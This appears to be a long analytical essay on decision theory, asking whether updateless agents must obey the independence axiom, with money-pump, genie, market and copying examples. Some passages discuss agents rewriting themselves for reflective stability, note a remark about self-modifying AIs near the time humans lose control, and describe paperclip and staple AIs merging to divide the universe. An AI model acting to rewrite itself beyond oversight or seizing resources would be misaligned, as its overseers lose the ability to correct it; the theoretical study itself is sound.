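This agent doesn't value plans for their own sake either. Its outcomes are sums of money, and it would take the million even if it first heard of the arrangement after drawing its ticket, when it had no plan to follow. An updateless agent treats every choice as though it were static, meaning that "all decisions are irrevocably made before the resolution of any uncertainty" (Machina, quoted in Etchart 2002).

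Gustafsson could object that the agent does prefer the gamble, since it would choose the gamble over the million if someone offered it the two outright. Whether he is right depends on which lottery we associate with gambling after the draw. Under the agent's current probabilities, that lottery is a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but under its prior, gambling is part of a policy whose lottery also covers the other 89 tickets. We can't determine which lottery to use from the agent's ranking of lotteries.

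*Money-Pump Arguments* uses the current probabilities, arguing that only the agent's preferences between options that are still feasible should guide its choice. But this is the separability principle, which the attack on resolute choice is meant to defend. The charge of acting against one's preferences fits an agent that ranks its options again after the draw and then overrides the new ranking, but the charge is circular when made against an agent that never ranks them again.

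However, this reply shows only that the updateless agent is consistent, not that anyone has a good reason to choose as it does. Gustafsson asks why an agent should care, at a later choice, about something it could have had earlier. We can also ask why an updateless agent should choose between two prizes it can still win on the basis of one it can't. The answer "because my preferences are about policies" restates how the agent chooses without giving a reason to choose that way.

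### When does the agent fix its plan?

Resolute choice also seems to require a special moment when the agent makes its plan. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent with weight p² receives $5 million or enters the draw from 100 tickets. The best plan depends on when the agent makes it.

| When the agent makes its plan | Value of planning to take the million | Value of planning to gamble | Best plan |
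|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin toss | 1.25 | 1.2925 | Gamble |
| After the toss, before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 | Take the million |
| After drawing one of the 11 tickets | 1 | 1.653 | Gamble |

In the first row, the safe plan gives a certainty of at least $1 million and an even chance of $5 million, so its value is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The risky plan gives a 99.5 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 55 per cent chance of $5 million, so its value is 0.995² + 0.55², or about 1.2925. The small chance of nothing matters less before the toss than after it, because neither plan yet offers the certainty of exactly $1 million that later makes the safe plan attractive.

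Two resolute agents with the same ranking, information and options could therefore act differently because one made its plan a minute earlier, and it is hard to see why that minute should matter. An agent that maximises expected utility, with the same utilities for the prizes, would plan to gamble whichever of the three moments it planned at.

An updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan, but it needs a prior, and the same difficulty arises. It gambles if its prior dates from before the coin toss, and takes the million if its prior already includes the result. So to know what the agent will do, we need to know which prior it has, not just that it ranks policies by its prior.

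A designer can supply a prior that predates every observation, but people can't easily say what they believed before they learned anything. A very early prior also forces the agent to consider many more possible worlds, so an agent with limited computing power may choose its policy badly. A later prior is easier to use but loses some of what the agent gains by not updating. For example, an agent whose prior already includes Omega's coin landing heads will refuse to pay.

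An expected utility maximiser can ignore this problem if nobody predicts it and its later probabilities come from its earlier ones by conditioning, because it would choose equally good actions whichever of those probabilities it used. An agent that violates independence has to settle on a prior even when it gambles with nobody predicting it.

### Why an agent might rewrite itself

Garrabrant argued that an agent should judge policies by the beliefs it had at the start, because an agent that updates will often want to replace its own way of deciding. An agent that doesn't want to do so is reflectively stable, and he wrote that reflective stability was what made him reject utility.

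Suppose an updating agent wants to maximise its expected balance and learns that it will face Dai's version of counterfactual mugging tomorrow. If it stays as it is, Omega will predict that it will refuse to pay, and the agent's balance will be 100. If it rewrites itself today so that it will pay, its expected balance is 5,050. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, even if it does not value updatelessness for its own sake.

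Copying can give an agent the same kind of reason. Suppose after someone copies the agent, copy 1 can give up $1 so that copy 2 receives $10. The agent cares only about its own money and thinks it is equally likely to be either copy. Before the copying, a policy of giving up the dollar is worth ½ × (−$1) + ½ × $10 = $4.50. But an updating agent keeps the dollar once it learns that it is copy 1, so it would rather rewrite itself before the copying to follow the policy.

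These calculations use expected values, but the argument doesn't always need them. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which a commenter raised in response to Garrabrant, Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
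| Pay on both | Gain $9,900 | Gain $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | Lose $100 | Gain $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 |
| Refuse on both | Nothing | Nothing |

An updating agent that sees heads reasons that paying $100 can't change what it would have done on tails, so it refuses. It also refuses on tails, so it ends up with nothing either way. Any agent that prefers more money to less would rather pay on both sides than refuse on both, whatever its attitude to risk. Even an agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome has a reason to rewrite itself before this game, though it has none before counterfactual mugging.

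An agent that violates independence may want to stop updating even if nobody predicts or copies it. Before the draw from 100 tickets, the agent with weight p² prefers the safe plan but knows that it will gamble if it updates, so it would rather rewrite itself to take the million. An expected utility maximiser gains nothing by rewriting itself in this case, because it would make the same choice before and after the draw.

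This gives a reason to judge policies from the standpoint of the start, which resolute choice did not, at least for an agent that can rewrite itself before drawing its ticket. It doesn't help an agent that has already drawn its ticket and still updates. That agent does best by its current ranking if it gambles, and rewriting itself now would only prevent that.

The time of the rewrite also determines which prior the agent will use. An updating agent that rewrites itself at noon evaluates its future policies with the probabilities it has then. If it learned in the morning that a coin landed heads, it gives no weight to tails, so it has no reason to design a successor that would pay on account of that coin. The argument therefore supports an agent that stops updating from the moment of the rewrite, not one that goes back to a time before it knew anything.

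One participant in the discussion did not accept that stability matters so much. They wanted their values to become more stable over time but were content for them to change moderately along the way. Someone who feels the same about their method of deciding may not mind that it is unstable, but they would still have to accept that, by their present preferences, they are passing up money.

In a brief comment on AI, Garrabrant suggested that systems that are transparent to themselves and can easily modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable, and so updateless. When asked whether he expected learned systems to do this, he said no, or at least probably not at the time humans lose all control.

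### The inherited utility function

Garrabrant went on to argue that giving up updating leads him to give up the independence axiom, and therefore utility. An agent that reasoned the way the usual argument for independence requires would refuse to pay Omega, and would then wish that it worked differently. So an agent can't both accept this style of argument and be reflectively stable.

This undermines an argument for the independence axiom, but an agent that pays Omega can still satisfy the axiom. Garrabrant also said he aimed to replace utility functions with something more general that is compatible with them.

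When another participant objected that UDT still has utility functions, a third, apparently Vladimir Nesov, asked where those functions come from. He suggested that they come mainly from updating agents. Such an agent acts in many hypothetical situations, and its choices across them must be consistent with each other, which forces its preferences into the form of expected utility. The agent may then adopt UDT to become reflectively stable. It keeps its utility function, but it now makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it no longer needs the function to keep many choices consistent.

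This explains how UDT could have acquired an assumption that nothing in the theory supports. It doesn't follow that an agent with an inherited utility function should drop it. The agent would judge that change by its current utility function, and by that standard no other way of ranking policies can lead to a better choice. People also keep many preferences after the circumstances that produced them have gone. But this doesn't give an agent that started with some other ranking a reason to adopt expected utility.

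### Would the agent keep its ranking?

In the same discussion, someone claimed that utility functions are the only known reflectively stable way of holding values. If that were true, a self-modifying agent that started with another ranking might eventually replace it with a utility function. For updateless agents, there is a simple argument against this.

Suppose the agent can replace itself with any program, and that a program affects what happens only through the policy it carries out. Each program then yields a lottery, and the agent ranks programs by their lotteries. A program with the agent's own prior and ranking carries out a top-ranked policy, so no other program ranks higher. This argument doesn't require utilities or the independence axiom. It applies to any total preorder, as long as there is a best policy.

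For example, the updateless agent with weight p² would not turn itself into an expected utility maximiser before the draw from 100 tickets, because its successor would then gamble and the agent would rather have one that takes the million. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities for the prizes would not want to adopt the weight p² either, because it prefers to gamble.

Demski's *Understanding Trust* presents a formal model in which self-modification is one kind of action. A policy assigns an action to every observation, and observations include memories. An updateless agent in this model doesn't need a separate rule for rewriting itself, because the policies it ranks already include the possible rewrites.

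The argument shows only that the agent can keep its ranking. A successor that followed the best policy from a list, without ranking anything, would do equally well. The agent has a reason to preserve the rest of its ranking only if it may face choices that the list doesn't cover.

A program can also affect the world in ways that don't depend on its policy. For instance, some programs take longer to run, and independence can make the best policy much easier to find. If computing time is scarce, the agent with weight p² might do better by its own ranking with a successor that maximises expected utility. Someone might also pay agents for having a utility function. In both cases the agent would adopt expected utility because of these effects, and an agent facing different ones might not.

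### Avoiding free information

Peter Wakker pointed out in 1988 that an agent that violates independence may pay to avoid free information, even though it can always ignore what it learns. Here too, updating causes the problem.

In the draw from 100 tickets, suppose the agent with weight p² can decide what to do with the 11 tickets before it knows whether it has drawn one of them. It chooses the million, and its prospects are worth 1. Now suppose someone offers to tell it first, for free, whether it has drawn one of the 11, and to let it decide afterwards. If it updates, it will gamble when it hears that it has. A sophisticated agent foresees this and values the offer at 0.9901. It would therefore pay up to 0.0099 not to hear the information, which, though accurate, would lead it to a choice it doesn't want to make.

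An agent choosing among policies has no such problem. Free information adds policies in which its action depends on what it hears, and removes none of the old ones, in which it acts the same way whatever it hears. As long as the old policies yield the same lotteries as before, the best policy in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. This holds for any total preorder. For example, the updateless agent with weight p² can listen to the news about its ticket and still take the million.

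Information can still hurt an updateless agent if other people react to what it knows. Suppose the agent has a balance of 100, with an even chance of losing all of it, and can insure the whole sum for 50. A free test would show whether the loss will happen, but insurers won't deal with anyone who has taken it, because they expect only those who will suffer the loss to buy insurance. For the agent with weight p², being insured is worth 50 and being uninsured is worth (½)² × 100 = 25, so it avoids the test. Ignoring the result wouldn't help, because taking the test removes the option of buying insurance.

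An agent that maximises the expected square root of its balance also avoids the test, since √50 is about 7.1 and half of √100 is 5. Refusing free information for this reason does not show that an agent violates independence. An updateless agent might take the test and still keep its insurance. Its best policy is to buy insurance whatever the test shows, and an insurer that could verify this policy would lose nothing on average by selling to it. The agent would then pay 50 even after learning that its money was safe.

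## Which arguments for expected utility do not depend on updating?

Garrabrant was right that the money-pump arguments for independence assume updating, but he said the same of every argument for utility he knew of. Independence compares lotteries at a single moment, so an argument for it need not involve observations. A good argument about a single choice made from the prior would refute his general claim and would also apply to updateless agents.

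### A genie with a lookup table

*On The Independence Axiom* calls Benja Fallenstein's *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* (2012) the most rigorous defence of that view on LessWrong. Fallenstein's post describes a choice of this kind. You own a genie, an AI that reasons perfectly about probabilities and can survey every possible lookup table. Each table lists what to do in every situation the genie might face. You write a formula that ranks the tables, and the genie follows the top-ranked one. A lookup table is a policy, so the genie is already choosing a policy, as an updateless agent does.

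Fallenstein first assumes reduction and a total preorder, which Garrabrant's procedure also needs. She then adds independence, which she illustrates with a letter from Omega. On Saturday Omega will toss a fair coin, and you must post your bet now. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game and probably send you a book worth about $60. Fallenstein reasons that if you knew Omega was still there, you would bet on heads, and if you knew it had gone, you wouldn't care. Your bet doesn't affect whether Omega leaves, so you should bet on heads.

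This example makes independence look easier to accept than it is. Either bet gives you a 48.5 per cent chance of $1 and a 3 per cent chance of the book. The remaining 48.5 per cent is a chance of $10,000 if you bet on heads and of $100 if you bet on tails. Anyone who thinks that improving one prize improves a lottery will bet on heads. This includes the agent with weight p², even though that agent violates independence.

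The draw from 100 tickets is a harder test. When the choice is only between the gamble and the million, this agent prefers the gamble. By Fallenstein's reasoning, it should therefore plan to gamble if it draws one of the 11 tickets, but it ranks the safe plan higher.

Fallenstein defends the step by comparing it to a rule about evidence. You can't expect an experiment to make a hypothesis more likely whichever way it comes out, because you should then find the hypothesis more likely already. Similarly, she argues, if one result would make a plan more attractive than it seems now, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. If the agent with weight p² updates, it breaks this rule, because either result makes the risky plan more attractive. It values the plan at 0.9901 before the draw, at 1 after drawing one of the 89 tickets, and at 1.653 after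 drawing one of the 11.

The rule about evidence follows from the mathematics of probability. The present probability of a hypothesis is the average of its probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. No such theorem shows that a plan's value is the average of its values after each result, which is the linearity that Fallenstein wants to establish.

Her rule also depends on what it means for a result to make a plan more attractive. If it means that the agent, having seen the result, ranks the plan by what can still happen, then the rule assumes updating. An updateless agent values the risky plan at 0.9901 both before and after the draw, so it expects no improvement. If it means that the agent, before seeing anything, compares the lotteries that would remain after each result, then the rule involves no updating, but it restates the independence axiom and gives no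 further reason to accept that axiom.

*On The Independence Axiom* concedes more to Fallenstein than it needs to. It accepts that independence is very nearly trivial for a genie that chooses once, from outside time, and objects only that real agents make decisions in sequence. But a genie with the p² ranking can also choose once from outside time, though it picks a different table.

Fallenstein has another argument that doesn't depend on updating. She writes that a 50 per cent chance is not a property of the world, so nobody can steer the world towards having it. On her view, someone who wants a particular probability distribution rather than particular outcomes is making a mistake. But the agent with weight p² wants money, not probabilities. It has to rank probability distributions because it can't choose outcomes directly, and so does an agent that maximises expected utility. Preferring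 $5 million to $1 million doesn't settle how much risk to take for the larger sum.

An argument by the philosopher Brian Weatherson also seems to depend on updating, although it involves no money pump. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, describes his Single Choice Principle: in a problem with only one real choice, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then X must be rational when the agent gets there. Weatherson argues that this forces rank-dependent agents to weight probabilities linearly. But an updateless agent can plan to take the million and then take it, judging both the plan and the act from its prior. The principle is a problem only for agents that should rank just what remains when they reach the choice. The sequel defends resolute agents in a similar way, arguing that the earlier question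 is about a whole gamble and the later one is about a fragment of it.

### Outcomes that exclude each other

A better candidate is the argument that prizes in a lottery can't complement each other as goods in a shopping basket can. Butter is worth more to someone who also has bread, because people eat the two together, so we can't find the value of a basket by valuing each item alone. But if a coin toss gives an agent A on heads and C on tails, the agent will never have both, so C can't make A more valuable. A defender of independence concludes that C should make no difference to whether A is better than B.

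This argument applies before any observation, and its premise, that mutually exclusive outcomes don't complement each other, does not require updating. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility accepts the premise, yet it pays Omega in counterfactual mugging because its policy affects what it gets if the coin lands tails. Garrabrant's claim is therefore too strong if it covers every argument for independence.

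The agent with weight p² can answer that it agrees about the prizes, since a million dollars buys the same things whichever lottery it came from. But the value of an extra chance of the million depends on how large the chance already is. Raising the chance from 99 to 100 per cent adds 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, to the lottery's value, while raising it from 0 to 1 per cent adds 0.0001. Only one prize can be won, but before the draw the agent holds all the chances at once. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lottery's value can depend on its overall pattern, or only on its outcomes taken one at a time.

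A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* recommended an analogy from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends a form of rank-dependent utility as rational. We may prefer a population in which people are more equal, even if total welfare is no higher. Buchak suggests that an agent may also care how good and bad fortune are spread over its possible future selves. A defender of independence will reply that the members of a population all exist, so one can really be worse off than another, whereas only one of the possible selves will exist. I have found no argument on either side that would persuade someone who started on the other. Independence is plausible, but a consistent agent can reject it.

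The argument also requires outcomes that exclude each other, which limits how well it applies to updateless agents. If someone copies an agent, and the agent doesn't know which copy it is, "copy 1 gets an apple" and "copy 2 gets an orange" can both be true. Likewise, outcomes for different programs on Dai's lists can occur together if more than one of the programs is running. When several possibilities are all real, one may complement another, as bread complements butter.

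### Writing the context into the outcome

Defenders of independence can describe the outcomes more fully, as they do by including disappointment in Allais's case and fairness in the case of Machina's mother. Fallenstein extends a similar example, in which a parent would rather toss a coin to decide which of two children gets an old car than pick one. Suppose the parent could also ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely. A parent who prefers the coin to the teacher already violates reduction, because both methods give each child the same chance. To satisfy reduction, the parent must count "the younger child got the car after a coin toss" as a separate outcome from "the younger child got the car on the teacher's word". The parent can then prefer the coin without violating reduction or independence.

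*On The Independence Axiom* raises the objection that the axiom forbids nothing if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, and a short construction confirms this. If we can represent a ranking of lotteries with numbers, where V(L) is the number for lottery L, we can describe each outcome x of L as "x, received from lottery L" and give it utility V(L). L's expected utility is then also V(L), because all its outcomes have that utility. Even the agent with weight p² maximises expected utility under this description.

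The post distinguishes an abstract version of the axiom, in which outcomes can include any context at all, from an applied version, in which outcomes are things like money or years of life. It argues that the first is empty and that people reasonably violate the second. There are positions between the two, however, because we can allow some redescriptions and not others:

- Outcomes may differ only in what happens in them, not in how probable they were. This fits Fallenstein's view that preferences should concern features of the world. It allows "after a coin toss" and "with a feeling of disappointment" but not "received from lottery L".
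- The agent must care about the added feature in other choices too. Someone who fears disappointment should be willing to pay not to learn how close they came to winning, and should choose differently if they will never hear the result.
- There must be a good reason to prefer one of the outcomes to the other. Fairness to one's children is such a reason. The bare fact that a different ticket would have paid more is arguably not.

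The last of these relies most on prior judgements about which preferences are reasonable, so people who disagree about risk may disagree about how to apply it. But under each of them, the axiom rules out some preferences, including those of the agent with weight p², because this agent cares only about its money.

### Building up from dominance

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Joyce start with an agent's preferences and show that we can represent them with utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, works in the other direction. He takes as given how probable each state of the world is and how good each outcome is, and asks which preferences an agent ought to have as a result. He uses three principles:

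1. Dominance: if one act gives a better outcome than another in every state, prefer it.
2. Correspondence: be indifferent between two acts if their states match up, with equal probabilities and equally good outcomes. For example, a prize on heads is as good as the same prize on an odd roll of a fair die.
3. Trade-offs: be indifferent between two acts if the first is better by some amount d in one set of states, the second is better by d in another set with the same probability, and they are equally good everywhere else.

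An agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C should prefer A to C. The principles together therefore imply many more preferences than any one of them does alone.

Easwaran notes that dominance and correspondence do not determine which is better, a coin toss that pays 3 units of value on heads and nothing on tails, or 1 unit for certain. With trade-offs, the agent can move 1.5 units from heads to tails without making the act better or worse. The act then pays 1.5 units either way, which is better than 1 unit by dominance. Similarly, an act that pays 6, 0 and 0 in three equally likely states becomes 4, 2 and 0 after one such move and 2, 2 and 2 after another, so it is as good as a certain 2, its expected value. If probabilities and values are ordinary numbers, dominance and trade-offs yield every preference that expected utility theory does among acts with finite expected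 values on the same set of states.

The method also covers some cases that expected utility theory doesn't. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses. The Leningrad game always pays one unit more. Both games have an infinite expected payment, but the Leningrad game is better by dominance.

This argument doesn't depend on updating either, because nobody observes anything in the construction and the acts could be whole policies. The principle of trade-offs takes the place of independence. Under this principle, moving a fixed amount of value between equally probable events makes no difference, whatever the agent already receives in those or any other events. The agent with weight p² accepts dominance and correspondence but rejects trade-offs. It values the coin toss for 3 units at 0.75 and a certain 1.5 at 1.5, because moving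 1.5 units from one side of the coin to the other removes the risk.

The principle also needs facts about how much better one outcome is than another. The standard theory gets these facts from the agent's choices among gambles, but Easwaran can't, because he wants to derive those choices. He leaves open what determines the facts. Different facts would lead to different advice, as they did for the two agents considering a coin toss for $100, one of which valued it at $50 and the other at $25.

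The theory in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* needs assumptions about as strong as those of classical expected utility theory, as the paper's abstract acknowledges. Its advantage is that a critic can replace one principle and keep the rest. Easwaran suggests that a modified principle of trade-offs might suit risk-sensitive agents.

### Many gambles at once

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong (2009) drops independence and tries to recover expected utility from the number of gambles an agent will face. He writes that if we reject independence, we have to consider the gambles as a whole, and that a large collection of them clusters more tightly around its average than each gamble does alone.

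Suppose the agent with weight p² gains 2 or loses 1 on each gamble, depending on the toss of a separate fair coin, and cares about the total.

| Number of gambles | Average total | Standard deviation | Value with weight p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 41.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 4,915 |

The average total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the standard deviation, which measures the spread, grows only with the square root of that number. The agent refuses one gamble but accepts three, and it values 10,000 of them at 98 per cent of their average total.

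Armstrong concludes that an agent that isn't risk-loving, and expects to meet many gambles whose standard deviations stay below some limit, should follow expected utility, which "sneaks in via aggregation". This assumes that the gambles are independent, that their results add up, and that the agent considers a total with very little spread almost as good as getting its average for certain. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome doesn't meet the last condition, so it refuses the bottom row because of the possible loss of 10,000.

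Easwaran raises two objections to arguments from the long run. The first is that a series of choices can be good overall and still contain bad ones. This objection has little force for an updateless agent, which judges its whole policy rather than each choice by itself. The second is that no finite number of gambles removes the chance of a bad total, so we still need a principle for weighing that chance against the likely gain. Armstrong's assumption about narrow spreads is such a principle, though a weaker one than independence.

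The assumption that gambles are independent is harder to satisfy from an early prior, because an agent that has observed very little is unsure about things that affect most of its later choices together, such as which laws of nature hold. This uncertainty doesn't average out however many choices the agent makes. For example, if a single coin settles all 100 gambles, the total is a gain of 200 or a loss of 100. The agent with weight p² values this at −25 and refuses.

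*On The Independence Axiom* objects to the assumption that gains and losses add together, since investment returns usually multiply. Suppose an agent repeatedly stakes all its wealth on a coin toss that returns a gain of 50 per cent or a loss of 40 per cent. Its average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, to about 131 times the original sum after 100 rounds. But if it wins 50 tosses and loses 50, it has about half a cent left of every dollar. The average comes from a few enormous fortunes, and the spread grows relative to the average as the rounds continue.

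Even where Armstrong's result holds, it doesn't establish the independence axiom, because it is about aggregation, where an agent receives the results of gambles A and B together, and independence is about receiving one or the other. An agent could treat thousands of small bets almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would and still have Allais's preferences about a single draw for $5 million.

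### Small parts of a large lottery

Mixtures have a similar approximation of their own. Suppose an agent's ranking is smooth, meaning that small changes in probability change the value V of a lottery gradually and without kinks. If the agent starts with lottery P and changes the probabilities slightly, the change in value is approximately

Σ (change in the probability of x) × h(x),

where h(x) is the rate at which V rises as x becomes more probable. This is the formula for a change in expected utility, with h as the utility function. Economists call h the local utility function of P. A smooth ranking therefore treats small changes to one large lottery as an expected-utility maximiser would, but h can be different for a different starting lottery.

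A simple case is an agent that likes a high average and dislikes variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It values a lottery at m − k × variance, where m is the mean and k measures its dislike of spread. Differentiating this with respect to the probability of x, and dropping a constant, gives

h(x) = x − k(x − m)².

Suppose k is 0.01 and the agent's prior gives it an even chance of 0 or 100, so m is 50. In a situation with a 1 per cent probability, it can replace what it would have received with either 60 for certain or an even chance of 40 or 100.

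| Option | Value on its own | Local utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for certain | 60 | 59 |
| Even chance of 40 or 100 | 61 | 57 |

The gamble is better on its own, but it is worse as a hundredth part of the agent's prospects, because 100 is far from the overall mean of 50. The local calculation gives a difference of 0.02 in the value of the whole policy, and the exact difference is 0.0197.

This agent also violates dominance, which is a serious defect. Its local utility rises until x reaches m + 1/(2k), which is 100 here, and then falls. The local utility of 100 is 75, but that of 120 is 71. The larger sum would add so much variance that the agent would rather receive 100 than 120 in the unlikely situation. Smoothness alone doesn't make a ranking sensible. To avoid this defect, a designer would need a ranking whose local utility functions always rise.

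The ranking with weight p² has no such defect. Suppose an agent uses this ranking, and over its whole prior it has probability a of ending up with at least $1 million and probability b of ending up with $5 million. With the usual utilities, the value of this prospect is a² + b². In some very unlikely situation, the agent can take $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gambling lowers a by 1/11 of the situation's probability and raises b by 10/11 of it, so the agent gambles if 10b is greater than a. If a is 50 per cent, the agent gambles when b is 10 per cent and takes the million when b is 2 per cent.

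Being updateless can make an agent's violations of independence harder to see. For an updateless agent with an early prior, almost every situation it might meet is a very small part of the whole lottery. If it is deciding about only one of these situations, and its ranking is smooth, it will behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. An updating agent with the same ranking sets aside the rest of its prior after each observation, so each choice becomes the whole lottery and its violations are easier to see.

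However, a policy covers every situation at once. If the agent gambles in thousands of unlikely situations, b may rise enough to change the local utility function, and the agent can no longer settle each choice separately. The approximation also fails for rankings that aren't smooth. For example, an agent that looks only at the worst outcome reacts sharply when the chance of a disaster rises from zero to one in a billion. Local utility explains why expected utility may often be a good approximation, but it doesn't require an agent to satisfy independence.

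### Agents in a market

Competition might favour agents that obey independence even if no argument shows that they must. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a reader, apparently Steven Byrnes, asked whether such agents would systematically gain control of more resources than others in a free market with many kinds of AI agents. Another reader replied that the answer depends on how we measure success. Agents that maximise expected resources will do well if we measure success by expected resources, but a different measure will favour different agents.

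A repeated bet illustrates the reply. A coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and two bettors, each starting with a wealth of 1, can bet on it at even odds. One stakes everything on heads each round, which maximises expected wealth. The other stakes a fifth of its wealth on heads each round, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

| Bettor | Chance of having anything after 20 rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
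|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes everything | About 1 in 27,000 | 38.3 | 0 |
| Stakes a fifth | Certain | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Both bettors maximise expected utility and so satisfy independence. The first has much the higher average, but it is almost certain to be ruined.

In a market, the agents' own bets set the odds. Suppose every agent spends all its wealth each round on tickets for heads and tickets for tails, and the holders of winning tickets share all the money in proportion to what they spent on them. If one agent spends 60 per cent of its wealth on heads and another spends 70 per cent, the ratio of the second agent's wealth to the first's is multiplied by 0.7/0.6 after heads and by 0.3/0.4 after tails. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, this ratio typically falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value after 200 rounds. In general, agents that split their wealth according to the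 true probabilities outgrow agents that use any other fixed split.

The agent that spends 70 per cent on heads may satisfy independence. It might maximise expected logarithmic utility but wrongly believe that heads has a probability of 70 per cent, in which case the market eliminates it because of that false belief.

An agent that violates independence can survive in the same market. Suppose an agent knows the true probabilities, uses the logarithm of its wealth as its utility, and in each round weights a gain of probability p by p². It gives a gain on heads a weight of 0.6², or 0.36, and a gain on tails a weight of 0.4², or 0.16. If a heads ticket costs between 36 and 84 per cent of its payout, the agent considers neither bet worth the risk. It then buys both tickets in proportion to their prices, so its wealth stays the same whichever way the coin lands. If the only other agent splits its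 wealth 60 to 40 between heads and tails, the price of heads settles at 60 per cent of the payout, and each agent keeps its share of the wealth indefinitely.

This market is too simple to show which agents would prosper in a real economy, because agents can bet on every possible result and none of them spends anything outside the market. But it is enough to show that selection need not favour independence, since selection depends on how agents bet, and agents with different rankings can place the same bets.

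Selection also depends on what actually happens, whereas an updateless agent judges its policy by everything that might have happened. If Omega tosses one coin for the whole market, and the coin lands on the side where Omega asks for money, the agents that refuse to pay end up 100 richer than those that pay. If Omega instead tosses a separate coin for each of many encounters, the agents that pay soon become richer, because they collect 10,000 about half the time.

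## Which updateless agents do not maximise expected utility?

The agent with weight p² violates independence because it is cautious about risk. Other proposed agents violate it because they exist in several copies, act for more than one party, have no single prior, or want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. An agent is an example of what Garrabrant described only if it ranks policies by its prior, its ranking of lotteries is a total preorder, and that ranking violates independence even when outcomes include everything the agent cares about. Several of the proposed agents do not meet all three conditions.

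### Two copies and three buttons

Two months before he published UDT, Dai argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that independence makes sense for uncertainty about which possible world is actual, since only one is real. But an agent may also be unsure where it is within a world. All the places it might be are then real, and what happens in one can affect what it wants in another.

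His example is a game with vaccines. Someone copies the agent while it sleeps, and the original and the clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent wants at least one of the original and the clone to be immune. Exactly one vaccine works, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the one that works.

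| Button both copies press | Chance that a given copy is immune | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent should press C. If we describe the outcomes from one copy's point of view, C is an even chance of "I get vaccine A" or "I get vaccine B", and the agent prefers this mixture to either outcome for certain, as Dai's agent with the fruit boxes preferred the mixed box. Dai says that "immunizes me with vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because its value depends on what the other copy gets. If we instead describe what happens to both copies, pressing C has the same consequences wherever the agent is, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

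An updateless agent ranks policies by what happens to both copies. It can assign utility 1 to every outcome in which someone is immune and 0 to the rest, and press C because that maximises expected utility. The game therefore shows that we shouldn't apply independence to the chance of being one copy or the other, but it isn't an example of an updateless agent whose ranking of complete outcomes violates independence.

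In the comments, Nesov extended the argument to ordinary uncertainty, reasoning that agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist. Each could produce 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what the other wants. Each agent's goal gets half a unit on average if both serve themselves, but 5 units if both serve each other. Agents that maximise expected utility can make this trade for the same reason they can pay Omega. But Dai suggested that trade on a large enough scale might lead all sufficiently reflective agents to adopt one compromise set of preferences, which need not have an expected-utility form.

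### Merging two AIs

Dai already had an example of such a compromise. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, he compared how companies and AIs might cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows more than the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, and Dai thought that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do. Two AIs could merge by creating a third to act for both.

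Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two AIs that would refuse to merge into an expected utility maximiser. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and they could both fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or by splitting the universe in half.

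Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI are considering a merger. The merged AI would have a 90 per cent chance of success if it made paperclips and an 89 per cent chance if it made staples. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it won't agree to the merger. To satisfy both, the merged AI must prefer tossing a coin between the two goals to pursuing either for certain. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, because the expected utility of a mixture is never higher than that of the best option in it.

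One reader suggested that the AIs could avoid the problem by handing over their resources, tossing a coin that both trust, and only then building a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. This would work, and the successor would satisfy independence, but the arrangement as a whole would still follow a ranking that puts the coin toss first. The AIs could also choose weights that make the two goals exactly equal, about 0.497 for paperclips and 0.503 for staples. The merged AI would then be willing to toss a coin. But if it later found that one goal was slightly easier than it had thought, it would stop tossing and pursue that goal every time.

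Dai says that each AI would need a chance close to 50 per cent. Another reader pointed out that this depends on how the AIs would do without a merger. An AI that expects to win a war 30 per cent of the time should accept a chance slightly above 30 per cent. The merged AI might then have to prefer an uneven lottery, which expected utility also rules out.

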